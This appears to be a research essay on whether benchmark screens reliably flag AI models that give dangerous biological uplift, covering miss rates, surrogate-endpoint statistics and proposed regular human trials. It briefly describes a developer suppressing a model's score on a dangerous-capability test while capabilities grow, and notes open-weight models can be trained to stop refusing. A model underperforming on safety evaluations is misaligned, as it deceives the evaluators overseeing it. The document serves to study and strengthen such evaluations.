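OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual safeguards. They concluded that the model was weak at this. But OpenAI had told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, to imitate someone without specialist knowledge. The result is therefore little evidence of what the model might do for an expert who guided it, and because it rests on two people's opinions, chance could have greatly affected it.

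The trial of Beam and Kimi K3, in which most novices scored zero, raises a different problem. Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam adds nothing material beyond what comparable open-weight models offer. A dangerous model could still receive this rating if those models were equally dangerous, so the rating can't serve as a "not dangerous" result in a paired evaluation.

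Refusals may also partly explain Beam's lower average score in the trial, if the novices used a version that still refused. On a separate test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing, so a trial of such a model should use a version without refusals.

### What model reports leave out

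These difficulties are common enough that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They consulted 23 experts and wrote a checklist for reports of chemical and biological benchmarks. They argue that many model reports give too little information about how the developer ran its tests, what it found and how the results affected its conclusions.

Several of the gaps they describe make it hard to tell whether a screen missed something:

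- Reports may compare a model with "humans" without making clear how expert those people were, or give no human comparison at all.
- Readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects weak ability, weak elicitation or safeguards that were switched on during the test.
- Developers sometimes change a published benchmark. OpenAI, for example, turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into one with open-ended answers, so its scores are no longer comparable with the published ones.

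Under the checklist, developers should report which results would rule a capability in or out, the exact model version, the number of runs, the uncertainty of the scores, and what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong. This information would help with coding individual pairs.

A report could meet every criterion in McCaslin and colleagues' checklist and still not be enough to estimate a miss rate, because no item covers why the developer gave a particular model a deep evaluation or which other models went without one. They designed the checklist for judging the quality of reports on benchmarks, so this is more a limit of its scope than a flaw.

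Anthropic's recent cards include cut-offs and group sizes, but the automated and human results in a pair often come from different versions of a model. The company reports the highest automated score from several versions, while the red-teamers and trial participants use one earlier version without safeguards. For Mythos Preview, it used automated tests to confirm that the versions were similar. For Mythos 5, it expected them to be similar but did not compare them directly.

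### The published pairs

The table below includes each biology pair with a usable result on at least one of two screens. The lower cut-off is the experts' average on the virology test. The higher cut-off is a score above 0.80 on the first long-form task. A dash means there is no score.

A dangerous result also has two definitions. Under the broad one, the model *helped*, meaning that people clearly did better with it than a control group, or experts found it saved them substantial time. Under the strict one, people using the model at least *doubled* the control group's score or success rate. An asterisk marks a coding judgement that someone could reasonably dispute.

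| Model | Virology test | Long-form task | Deep evaluation | Helped? | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 models as a set | Above experts | – | Active Site laboratory trial | No* | No |
| Opus 4 | Above experts* | – | Planning trial, 2.53 times | Yes* | Yes* |
| Opus 4.5 | Above experts* | – | Protocol trial, 1.97 times | Yes | No* |
| Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.79 | Protocol trial, 6.6 critical failures | Unclear* | Unclear |
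| Mythos Preview | 57% | 0.81 | Protocol trial, 1.73 times | Yes* | No |
| Mythos 5 | 56% | 0.77 | Red-teaming and team exercises | Yes* | Unclear |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | – | Planning by ten novices | No* | No* |
| Beam | 52% | – | Planning by ten novices | No* | No* |

The table omits six other evaluations because they lack a usable score on either screen: RAND's trial of unnamed models, OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, the Los Alamos pilot with o1, Amazon's study, OpenAI's exercise with GPT-6.2 Astra, and an early trial in which Anthropic found a minor gain from Claude 3 Opus. It also omits the study of novices answering biology questions, because that study's questions overlapped with the screen's. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 count as one case.

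The clear results alone give four estimates of the miss rate. The last column shows the lowest and highest possible miss rates for the models in the table if every dash and every "unclear" can be counted as either positive or negative.

| Cut-off | Dangerous means | Hits | Misses | Miss rate | 95% upper limit | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' average on the virology test | Helped | 4 | 0 | 0% | 53% | 0% |
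| Experts' average on the virology test | Doubled | 1 | 0 | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.80 on the long-form task | Helped | 1 | 1 | 50% | 97% | 25% to 80% |
| 0.80 on the long-form task | Doubled | 0 | 0 | None | 100% | 0% to 100% |

The bounds are 0% in the first two rows because every model in the table scored above the experts on the virology test, so the screen could not have missed any of them, whatever the deep evaluations found. The lowest value in the third row applies if Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 would have passed 0.80 and Opus 4.6 did not help. Mythos 5 is then the only miss among four dangerous models. The highest value applies if Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 would not have passed 0.80 and Opus 4.6 did help, which gives four misses among five dangerous models.

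Even the 53% upper limit on the false-negative rate is too optimistic, because all four hits are Claude models. If the correlation between them is 0.5, they count as only 1.6 independent models, and the upper limit rises to 85%.

The bounds also leave out every model without a deep evaluation. If *u* of these models were unflagged, all *u* could be dangerous, so the upper bound on the miss rate at the lower cut-off is *u*/(4 + *u*). Six such models would put it at 60%, and 12 at 75%. Anthropic notes that Claude went from below the experts to well above them on the virology test within a year, so earlier Claude models belong in this group.

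### Which judgements change the answer

The next table shows the results of changing one judgement at a time under the broad definition. Each cell gives the number of misses, the number of dangerous models and the 95% upper limit on the miss rate.

| Change | Virology test | Long-form task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 4, 53% | 1 of 2, 97% |
| Opus 4.6 helped | 0 of 5, 45% | 2 of 3, 98% |
| Opus 4 did not help, going by the laboratory trial | 0 of 3, 63% | 1 of 2, 97% |
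| Mythos Preview did not help, going by the limit of 1.8 critical failures | 0 of 3, 63% | 1 of 1, 100% |
| Mythos 5 is left out for lack of a control group in biology | 0 of 3, 63% | 0 of 1, 95% |
| o1 helped, and the virology test would not have flagged it | 1 of 5, 66% | 1 of 2, 97% |

At the higher cut-off, one decision about Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview changes the estimated miss rate from 50% to zero or 100%. At the lower cut-off, the estimate stays at zero unless we add o1, because there are no other unflagged models, so its stability isn't evidence of robustness. Adding o1 as a miss would require both assumptions in the last row, and both are doubtful.

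Opus 4 greatly improved people's written plans, but it was also one of the models in the Active Site trial, where novices with AI did no better in the laboratory than novices without it. Both results can be correct, because writing a plan and doing laboratory work are different tasks. Under the strict definition, Opus 4 is the only dangerous model in the table. If it were classified by the laboratory result instead, the table would have no dangerous models, and we could not calculate a miss rate.

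The strict definition is also sensitive to small differences. Opus 4.5 falls short of a doubling by 0.03, far less than the uncertainty in a trial with 21 people. If we instead required a complete plan or protocol without critical failures, no model in the protocol trials would count as dangerous, and the screen would again have nothing to miss.

### When precaution looks like proof

Counting a model as dangerous because its developer treats it that way would lower the upper limit on the false-negative rate without any new experiments. It would add Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, all of which Anthropic released with its stricter safeguards. The virology test flagged all three, so the record would become seven hits and no misses, and the upper limit would fall from 53% to 35%.

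In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic justifies the safeguards partly by noting that the model is more capable than Sonnet 4.6, which it had "conservatively treated" as crossing the known-weapons threshold. Anthropic states that it would assume the same of Mythos 5 unless it had compelling evidence against it. These are sensible ways to decide on safeguards, but the decision depends partly on high test scores, so using it to confirm those scores would be circular.

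Anthropic (2026) reports in its announcement of a new safety policy that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily. It therefore can no longer make a strong case that their biological risk is low, but the test results don't make a strong case that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial the company supported did not settle the matter.

Precaution can also make later records less informative. Once suitable safeguards are in place, it matters less to Anthropic whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the company says it may then analyse the question in less detail. Its newer cards also put less emphasis on whether a test rules a capability in or out. A well-protected model is therefore likely to remain "unclear" in a table of pairs.

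### Where misses could still occur

If the screens flag every leading model, they cannot miss one. For known biological weapons, misses are now possible mainly among models that few people evaluate closely. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* similarly argues that there is little reason to keep checking new Claude models against the known-weapons threshold, except those in Haiku, Anthropic's line of small models.

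The monotonicity assumption also most needs testing on small models. A company that runs trials only on its frontier models would not find out if further training on biology had made a small model dangerous.

Open-weight models now score above experts on question-and-answer tests too. Task-based tests distinguish better between models, but their results depend more on the number of attempts. On a DNA task, Reflection AI's Beam averaged 28% over all attempts and 52% when only the best of three counted. A screen with a 40% cut-off would clear Beam on its average score but flag it on its best-of-three score.

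When a danger threshold is new, screens could miss even flagship models. One of Anthropic's screens for novel weapons compares models with 57 skilled people at designing RNA sequences. The lower cut-off is the score that beats three-quarters of those people, and the higher one is the best person's score. On average, Mythos 5 passed the lower cut-off but not the higher one. Anthropic decided that the model falls short of the novel-weapons threshold, though it found this much less clear than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 might already replace world-class experts in a few areas.

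If Anthropic is right that Mythos 5 has not crossed this threshold, there is no known dangerous model to test the screen on, and the miss rate is undefined. If Mythos 5 has crossed it, the estimated miss rate, based on this one model, is 0% at the lower cut-off and 100% at the higher one.

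## Predicting deep results from benchmark scores

Counting only hits and misses discards much of the information in a screen's scores. A dangerous model that scored one point below the cut-off and one that scored 40 points below it each count as one miss, although the second is a much more serious error. An analyst can instead estimate how the probability of a dangerous deep result rises with the score, then use that estimate to calculate a miss rate for any cut-off. However, the published pairs contain so few models that the calculated rate depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about the shape of that relationship.

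### A curve instead of a count

The usual choice is *logistic regression*, which fits an S-shaped curve:

P(dangerous at score *s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(*s* − *s*₅₀)/10))

Here *s*₅₀ is the score at which half of models are dangerous, and *b* is the slope. Every extra ten points multiplies the odds of danger by e^*b*. The expected miss rate at a cut-off is then

miss rate = sum of P over models at or below the cut-off / sum of P over all models

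The table shows two invented sets of paired results for six models. The sets differ only in whether the low-scoring dangerous model scored 50 or 30.

| Score | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | harmless | harmless | dangerous | harmless | dangerous | dangerous |
| Fitted probability of danger | 5% | 14% | 35% | 65% | 86% | 95% |
| Second set | dangerous | harmless | harmless | harmless | dangerous | dangerous |
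| Fitted probability of danger | 29% | 37% | 45% | 55% | 63% | 71% |

With a cut-off of 55, the screen misses one of three dangerous models in each set, a miss rate of 33%, but the two sets have different curves. In the first set, *b* is 1.21, so a score ten points higher more than triples the odds that a model is dangerous, and the expected miss rate for future models with similar scores is 18%. In the second, *b* is only 0.36 and the expected miss rate is 37%.

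If developers use only the score to choose which models to evaluate, their choice does not distort the curve, because the curve describes models at a given score. This is the Begg–Greenes assumption, applied to each score instead of to two groups. But if nobody has evaluated a model that scored below 50, the curve below 50 depends entirely on its assumed shape, and that part of the curve determines the miss rate.

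### Perfect separation

Now suppose the model at 50 was harmless and the one at 60 dangerous, so that every dangerous model outscored every harmless one. The ordinary estimate fails here, even though this looks like the best possible result for the screen. Logistic regression picks the slope that makes the observed results most probable. With *s*₅₀ at 55, a slope of 1 gives these six results a probability of 22%, a slope of 2 gives 48%, a slope of 5 gives 85% and a slope of 10 gives 99%. A steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated slope grows without limit. The curve becomes a step somewhere between 50 and 60, and the estimated miss rate for any cut-off in that gap is zero.

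Small samples often give no finite estimate, even when the true curve is gentle. If the true probabilities were those fitted to the first set above, results from six new models with the same scores would still give no finite estimate about 64% of the time.

The published pairs have the same problem. Four models have both a numerical virology score and a clear result under the broad definition of danger. Kimi K3 (50.5%) and Beam (52%) did not help people, while Mythos 5 (56%) and Mythos Preview (57%) did. This split is more likely due to differences between the trials than to a danger threshold between 52% and 56%, since Reflection AI tested novices, Anthropic tested biologists, and their trial designs differed. If Opus 4.6, which scored 48%, also helped, the scores would no longer separate the models that helped from those that did not.

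A weak prior on the slope keeps the estimate finite. The next table uses the perfectly separated results and a normal prior on *b*, centred on zero, with four different standard deviations.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Most probable *b* | Chance that a model scoring 45 is dangerous | Expected miss rate at a cut-off of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 36% | 31% |
| 1 | 1.12 | 25% | 19% |
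| 2.5 | 2.26 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 5.65 | 0.4% | 2% |

The six results are the same in every row, so the differences in slope come from the prior. A wide prior is not neutral either. An analyst who sets the standard deviation to 10 treats it as plausible that ten extra points multiply the odds of danger by more than 300 million. For a simple miss rate, the prior mattered less with every dangerous model found, but here extra models help mainly if they score near the point where danger begins, which developers do not know in advance.

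### Two proposals for forecasting uplift

Deep results usually come as numbers too, such as the ratio between the scores of people with and without the model. Using the ratio itself avoids having to decide how much uplift counts as dangerous. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression of the form

uplift = β₁ × (first benchmark) + β₂ × (second benchmark) + …

A developer would fit the coefficients to past trials and use them to estimate the uplift from each new minor version. It would then run a trial only as a spot check, or when the estimate exceeded a preset threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues expect each domain to need its own benchmarks, such as graduate-level biology exams for biological risk and exploit-writing challenges for cyber risk.

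Their review of published trials shows how little data there is to fit. It includes these uplift ratios from three of Anthropic's trials:

| Model | Attack planning, first trial | Attack planning, later trial | Virus reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.32 |
| Sonnet 4 | – | 1.7 | – |
| Opus 4 | – | 2.5 | 1.82 |
| Opus 4.5 | – | – | 1.97 |

Sonnet 3.7 has one set of benchmark scores but three uplift ratios, which range from 1.32 to 2.1. No combination of benchmarks could explain that difference, so the regression also needs a term for the trial. Within each of the two later trials, the newer and larger models had higher ratios, which is encouraging for the proposal. But there are only four models, so any three benchmarks could fit the differences between them perfectly, whatever the benchmarks measured. METR also notes that benchmark scores often correlate strongly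 across domains, which makes it hard to tell which benchmark predicts the ratios.

SecureBio proposes studying what happens during the trials to find "correlates of uplift." The term comes from vaccine research, where a correlate of protection is an easily measured immune response that predicts whether someone will fall ill. Researchers would record where participants failed and whether the model had misled them, then find or build a benchmark task that tests the same ability. If one model helps people avoid a common mistake and another does not, their benchmark scores should differ accordingly. SecureBio hopes that a few well-designed trials could then support much cheaper monitoring by benchmark.

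This approach gets more information from each trial, since the main result is a single ratio but the 77 people with AI can fail in many informative ways. The reanalysis of the Active Site cloning task traced many failures to wrong inputs and methods. Predicting how a newer model would change the result is harder. Even if the model gives the right advice where those participants went wrong, nobody knows how many of them would have failed at the next step.

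### What medicine asks of a surrogate

In medical research, a *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that replaces the outcome researchers care about. In a cancer trial, for example, they can measure tumour growth instead of deaths and get results years earlier.

A plausible surrogate can improve while the outcome it is meant to predict gets worse. After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats, and doctors hoped that suppressing these would prevent sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in 1,498 patients. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the researchers stopped the trial after an average of ten months per patient because patients on two of the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs had suppressed the extra beats.

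Something similar could happen if a developer trains a model to do badly on a biology benchmark. SecureBio warns that a company could suppress a model's score on a dangerous-capability test while the model's abilities continue to grow. The score would then fall even though the model was no less dangerous, and an evaluator relying on a curve fitted to earlier models would wrongly clear it.

Prentice set out the classic test in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A surrogate is valid if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. In practice, this means that once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome:

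P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

For AI, the treatment is access to a particular model and the surrogate is that model's score. The criterion then requires that two models with equal scores help people equally. Proving this is difficult, because a trial that finds no remaining difference may be too small to detect one. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

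A second test compares treatment effects across trials. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes individual-level association, where patients with a better surrogate result also have a better outcome, from trial-level association, where treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. The usual measure of trial-level association is *R*², the share of the variation in treatment effects on the outcome that the effects on the surrogate explain. A developer that wants to predict uplift from benchmark scores needs the trial-level kind.

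Validity within experiments doesn't guarantee validity across them. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level validation to changes in products built on language models, where a company wants to know if a cheap automated test can replace an experiment on users. Schultzberg proves that Prentice's criterion can hold within every experiment while the automated test gives no information about which changes help users, and that the reverse can also happen. So even good evidence that a benchmark's grading agrees with experts on individual answers does not show that higher-scoring models give more uplift.

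### How many trials validation takes

Buyse and colleagues had four trials of ovarian cancer treatments, with 1,194 patients, and found that four were too few for a trial-level analysis. They instead treated the hospitals in the two larger trials as separate units, which gave them 50 units. AI researchers can't do the same because a model's benchmark score is the same at every site, so splitting a trial by site adds no variation in the surrogate.

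Other medical evaluations have used dozens of trials. *The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* used 63 trials to assess whether the time until cancer progresses predicts survival. A common standard for a good surrogate is a trial-level *R*² of at least 0.6, or a correlation of at least 0.77. The next table shows the 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.77, using the standard approximation and treating each trial's result as exact.

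| Trials of different models | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.73 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.15 to 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.51 to 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.63 to 0.87 |

With eight trials, a benchmark that looks good enough could be nearly useless. (Researchers don't always wait for good evidence. In *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, a review of such evaluations, 47 studies declared the surrogate valid, but only 24 of these reported an *R*² of 0.6 or more and 15 gave no quantitative argument at all.)

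Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a lower threshold for the related problem of using safe tasks as proxies for dangerous ones, giving an *R*² above 0.25 as an example of strong predictive performance. At 0.25, the typical prediction error is only 13% smaller than it would be if the analyst ignored the proxy and always guessed the average. That may be useful for choosing which models to study first, but it is too weak a basis for concluding that a model is safe.

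Noise in the trials can also bias the estimate in either direction. If the errors in the cheap and expensive results are independent, the relationship looks weaker than it is. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a true *R*² of 0.6 appears as 0.24. If the errors are related, they can produce an apparent relationship where none exists. Long, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, simulated sets of ten trials in which screening changed neither the number of late-stage cancers nor the number of deaths. An ordinary regression still found a significant link between the two effects in 94% of the sets, because a group that has more late-stage cancers by chance also has more deaths. Benchmark scores and uplift trials normally use separate data, so for AI, noise is more likely to hide a relationship than to create a false one.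 A false one could arise when a trial's participants answer the benchmark's own questions.

A high correlation may not even show that a surrogate is valid. Three reviews of cancer screening, with 33, 39 and 57 trials, reached very different conclusions about whether late-stage cancer can replace death as an endpoint. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, simulated such trials to find out why. The average correlation was 0.61 when screening affected deaths only through cancer stage, and 0.41 when it changed the stage but prevented no deaths. They recommend relying on causal reasoning and supporting studies of each step rather than on correlations between trials, which favours SecureBio's approach over a regression on benchmark scores alone.

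Sasieni and colleagues add that by the time there are enough trials to validate a surrogate for a new type of screening, there are also enough to measure the effect on deaths directly. This objection is weaker for AI, because developers keep releasing models that no trial has tested. A validated benchmark would still be useful for those models, as long as the relationship between score and uplift stays the same.

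### From one generation to the next

One reason the relationship could change is that benchmarks reach a ceiling. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The top score on a text-only part of the virology test rose more than fourfold over that period, but on several older benchmarks the models levelled off well below 100%, probably in part because some of the official answers are wrong. If no model can score above 85%, a model that just reaches 85% and one that is far more capable get the same score, so the curve assigns them the same probability of danger.

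SecureBio's answer is to introduce a harder benchmark before the old one reaches its ceiling and run both on the same models for a while. This keeps the record of capabilities unbroken, but the link between scores and uplift carries over to the new benchmark only if some of the models run on both also have deep evaluations.

New abilities can also change what a score means. Two models might score the same on a written test but differ greatly in how much they help if one only answers questions and the other can plan a project, use software and check its own work. SecureBio gives the example of coding agents, whose benchmark scores rose steadily but whose use grew very quickly once they became good enough for real work. It doubts that anyone can predict where such a jump would come in biology.

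Pooling model generations can hide all of this. Schultzberg constructs two groups of cases where the cheap test is unrelated to the outcome within each group, yet the pooled *R*² is 0.81. Suppose older models scored about 30% and gave little uplift, while newer ones score about 55% and give more. A regression on all of them would find a strong relationship even if the score did not help to tell the dangerous newer models from the other newer ones, which is what developers need the screen to do.

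A simple miss rate has the same weakness, because it depends on the mix of dangerous models. Ransohoff and Feinstein, who described work-up bias in 1978, also warned that a medical test's sensitivity depends on the mix of patients. A test that works well in people with advanced disease may miss many early cases. Suppose a screen catches 95% of the models that are far past a danger threshold and 60% of those just past it. The miss rate is 12% if one dangerous model in five is just past the threshold, and 33% if four in five are. The first dangerous models of any new kind will probably all be just past the threshold, so a miss rate measured on an established danger is likely to be too low for a new one.

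Deep results can be overgeneralized in the same way. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly applied the arrhythmia trial's findings, which came from people who had recently had a heart attack, to people with quite different heart conditions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to treat a single trial as evidence about one configuration of model, task and users, and to state what further evidence a broader claim would need.

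Developers may not notice when the relationship changes. Schultzberg points out that once a company stops running deep evaluations on models that its screen clears, it no longer sees the outcomes that would reveal the drift. The data from the models it still evaluates can look exactly as before. Schultzberg's remedy is the same as for verification bias, random checks of cleared cases. These checks are needed even when there are many past cases. In simulations where the statistical model was correct and the rule for skipping experiments aimed for a 5% error rate, the true rate exceeded 5% in 20% of runs based on 100 past cases and in 6% of runs based on 400.

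### Forecasts of the Active Site result

There are too few trials for a regression, so people use judgement to predict real-world effects from benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this judgement by asking 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the Active Site result before it was known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their answers. The table gives median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

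| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8.2% | 16.2% | 1.98 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Every group of forecasters expected AI to help, but it did not. Chance is unlikely to explain their error, because if the true success rate with AI had been 16%, four or fewer successes among 77 people would have occurred only about 0.4% of the time. The forecasters made their predictions when models had recently begun to outscore experts on biology benchmarks, so the result counts against treating such scores as a sign of large uplift in the laboratory. This evidence is indirect, however, because Parry and colleagues did not compare people who had seen the scores with people who had not.

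Superforecasters' predictions were closest to the actual success rates, and virologists' were furthest away. But the virologists mainly overestimated how well novices would do without help, and their forecasts imply the smallest relative benefit from AI, so which group understood uplift best depends on the measure. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, although superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest in more than three-quarters of resampled data sets.

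The forecasters erred towards false alarms, but they may have overcorrected after learning the result, so they could still miss dangerous models. For a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, their median forecast for the group with AI was 7%, and half of the forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. For 2030, the median was 11%. The forecasters thus expected better models to barely change the outcome, whereas the reanalysis suggests that many failures came from bad advice that newer models no longer give. Parry and colleagues mention that benchmark scores have tended to rise faster than most forecasters expect. Someone who underestimates future scores and also expects them to matter little could greatly underestimate the results of future trials.

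### Regular trials to check the benchmarks

Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, wants to replace this guesswork with regular results. Righetti wrote METR's proposal to run large trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. Running an eight-week trial for every release would be impractical, because a company often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

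Two trials a year would cost $3.8 million if each cost $1.9 million, as the Active Site trial did. Righetti argues that this is comparable with the cost of benchmarks, because a benchmark loses much of its value once models beat the experts, often within months. That is true of expensive benchmarks, since a new one as costly as LAB-Bench every year would cost $2.9 million. But a new virology test every six months, at an estimated $0.4 million each, would cost $0.8 million a year. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and expects researchers to manage a large trial perhaps once a year.

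A shortage of skilled staff may be a bigger obstacle than money. Righetti considers skilled staff scarcer, especially people who can organise such a trial. Active Site needed four people working on nothing else for more than a year. Trials of whether AI helps teams of experts develop new weapons would be even harder, since experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

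Regular trials would be good at catching a large change in what leading models can do for novices. Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. By the power formula used earlier, a trial the size of Active Site's would have an 86% chance of detecting a rise of that size, from 6.6% to 21.6%. Validating a benchmark would take much longer. With one model per trial, it would take ten years to collect 20 results, and the benchmark would have changed several times by then. With three models per trial, it would take a little over three years, but the same chance errors in the shared control group would affect all three results.

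The choice of models would matter as much as their number. Each trial could include a leading model, a model that the screen had cleared, and a model from the previous trial. Repeating a model would show whether a change in results came from better models or from participants who had become better at using AI.

Under Righetti's plan, results can also come months after a model's release. If a model is released just after one trial begins, the next might not start for six months and would take another two to finish. Righetti thinks this delay is tolerable if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the company can still tighten its safeguards after a bad result. A company loses that ability once people have downloaded an open-weight model, so a deep evaluation of such a model has to come before its release.
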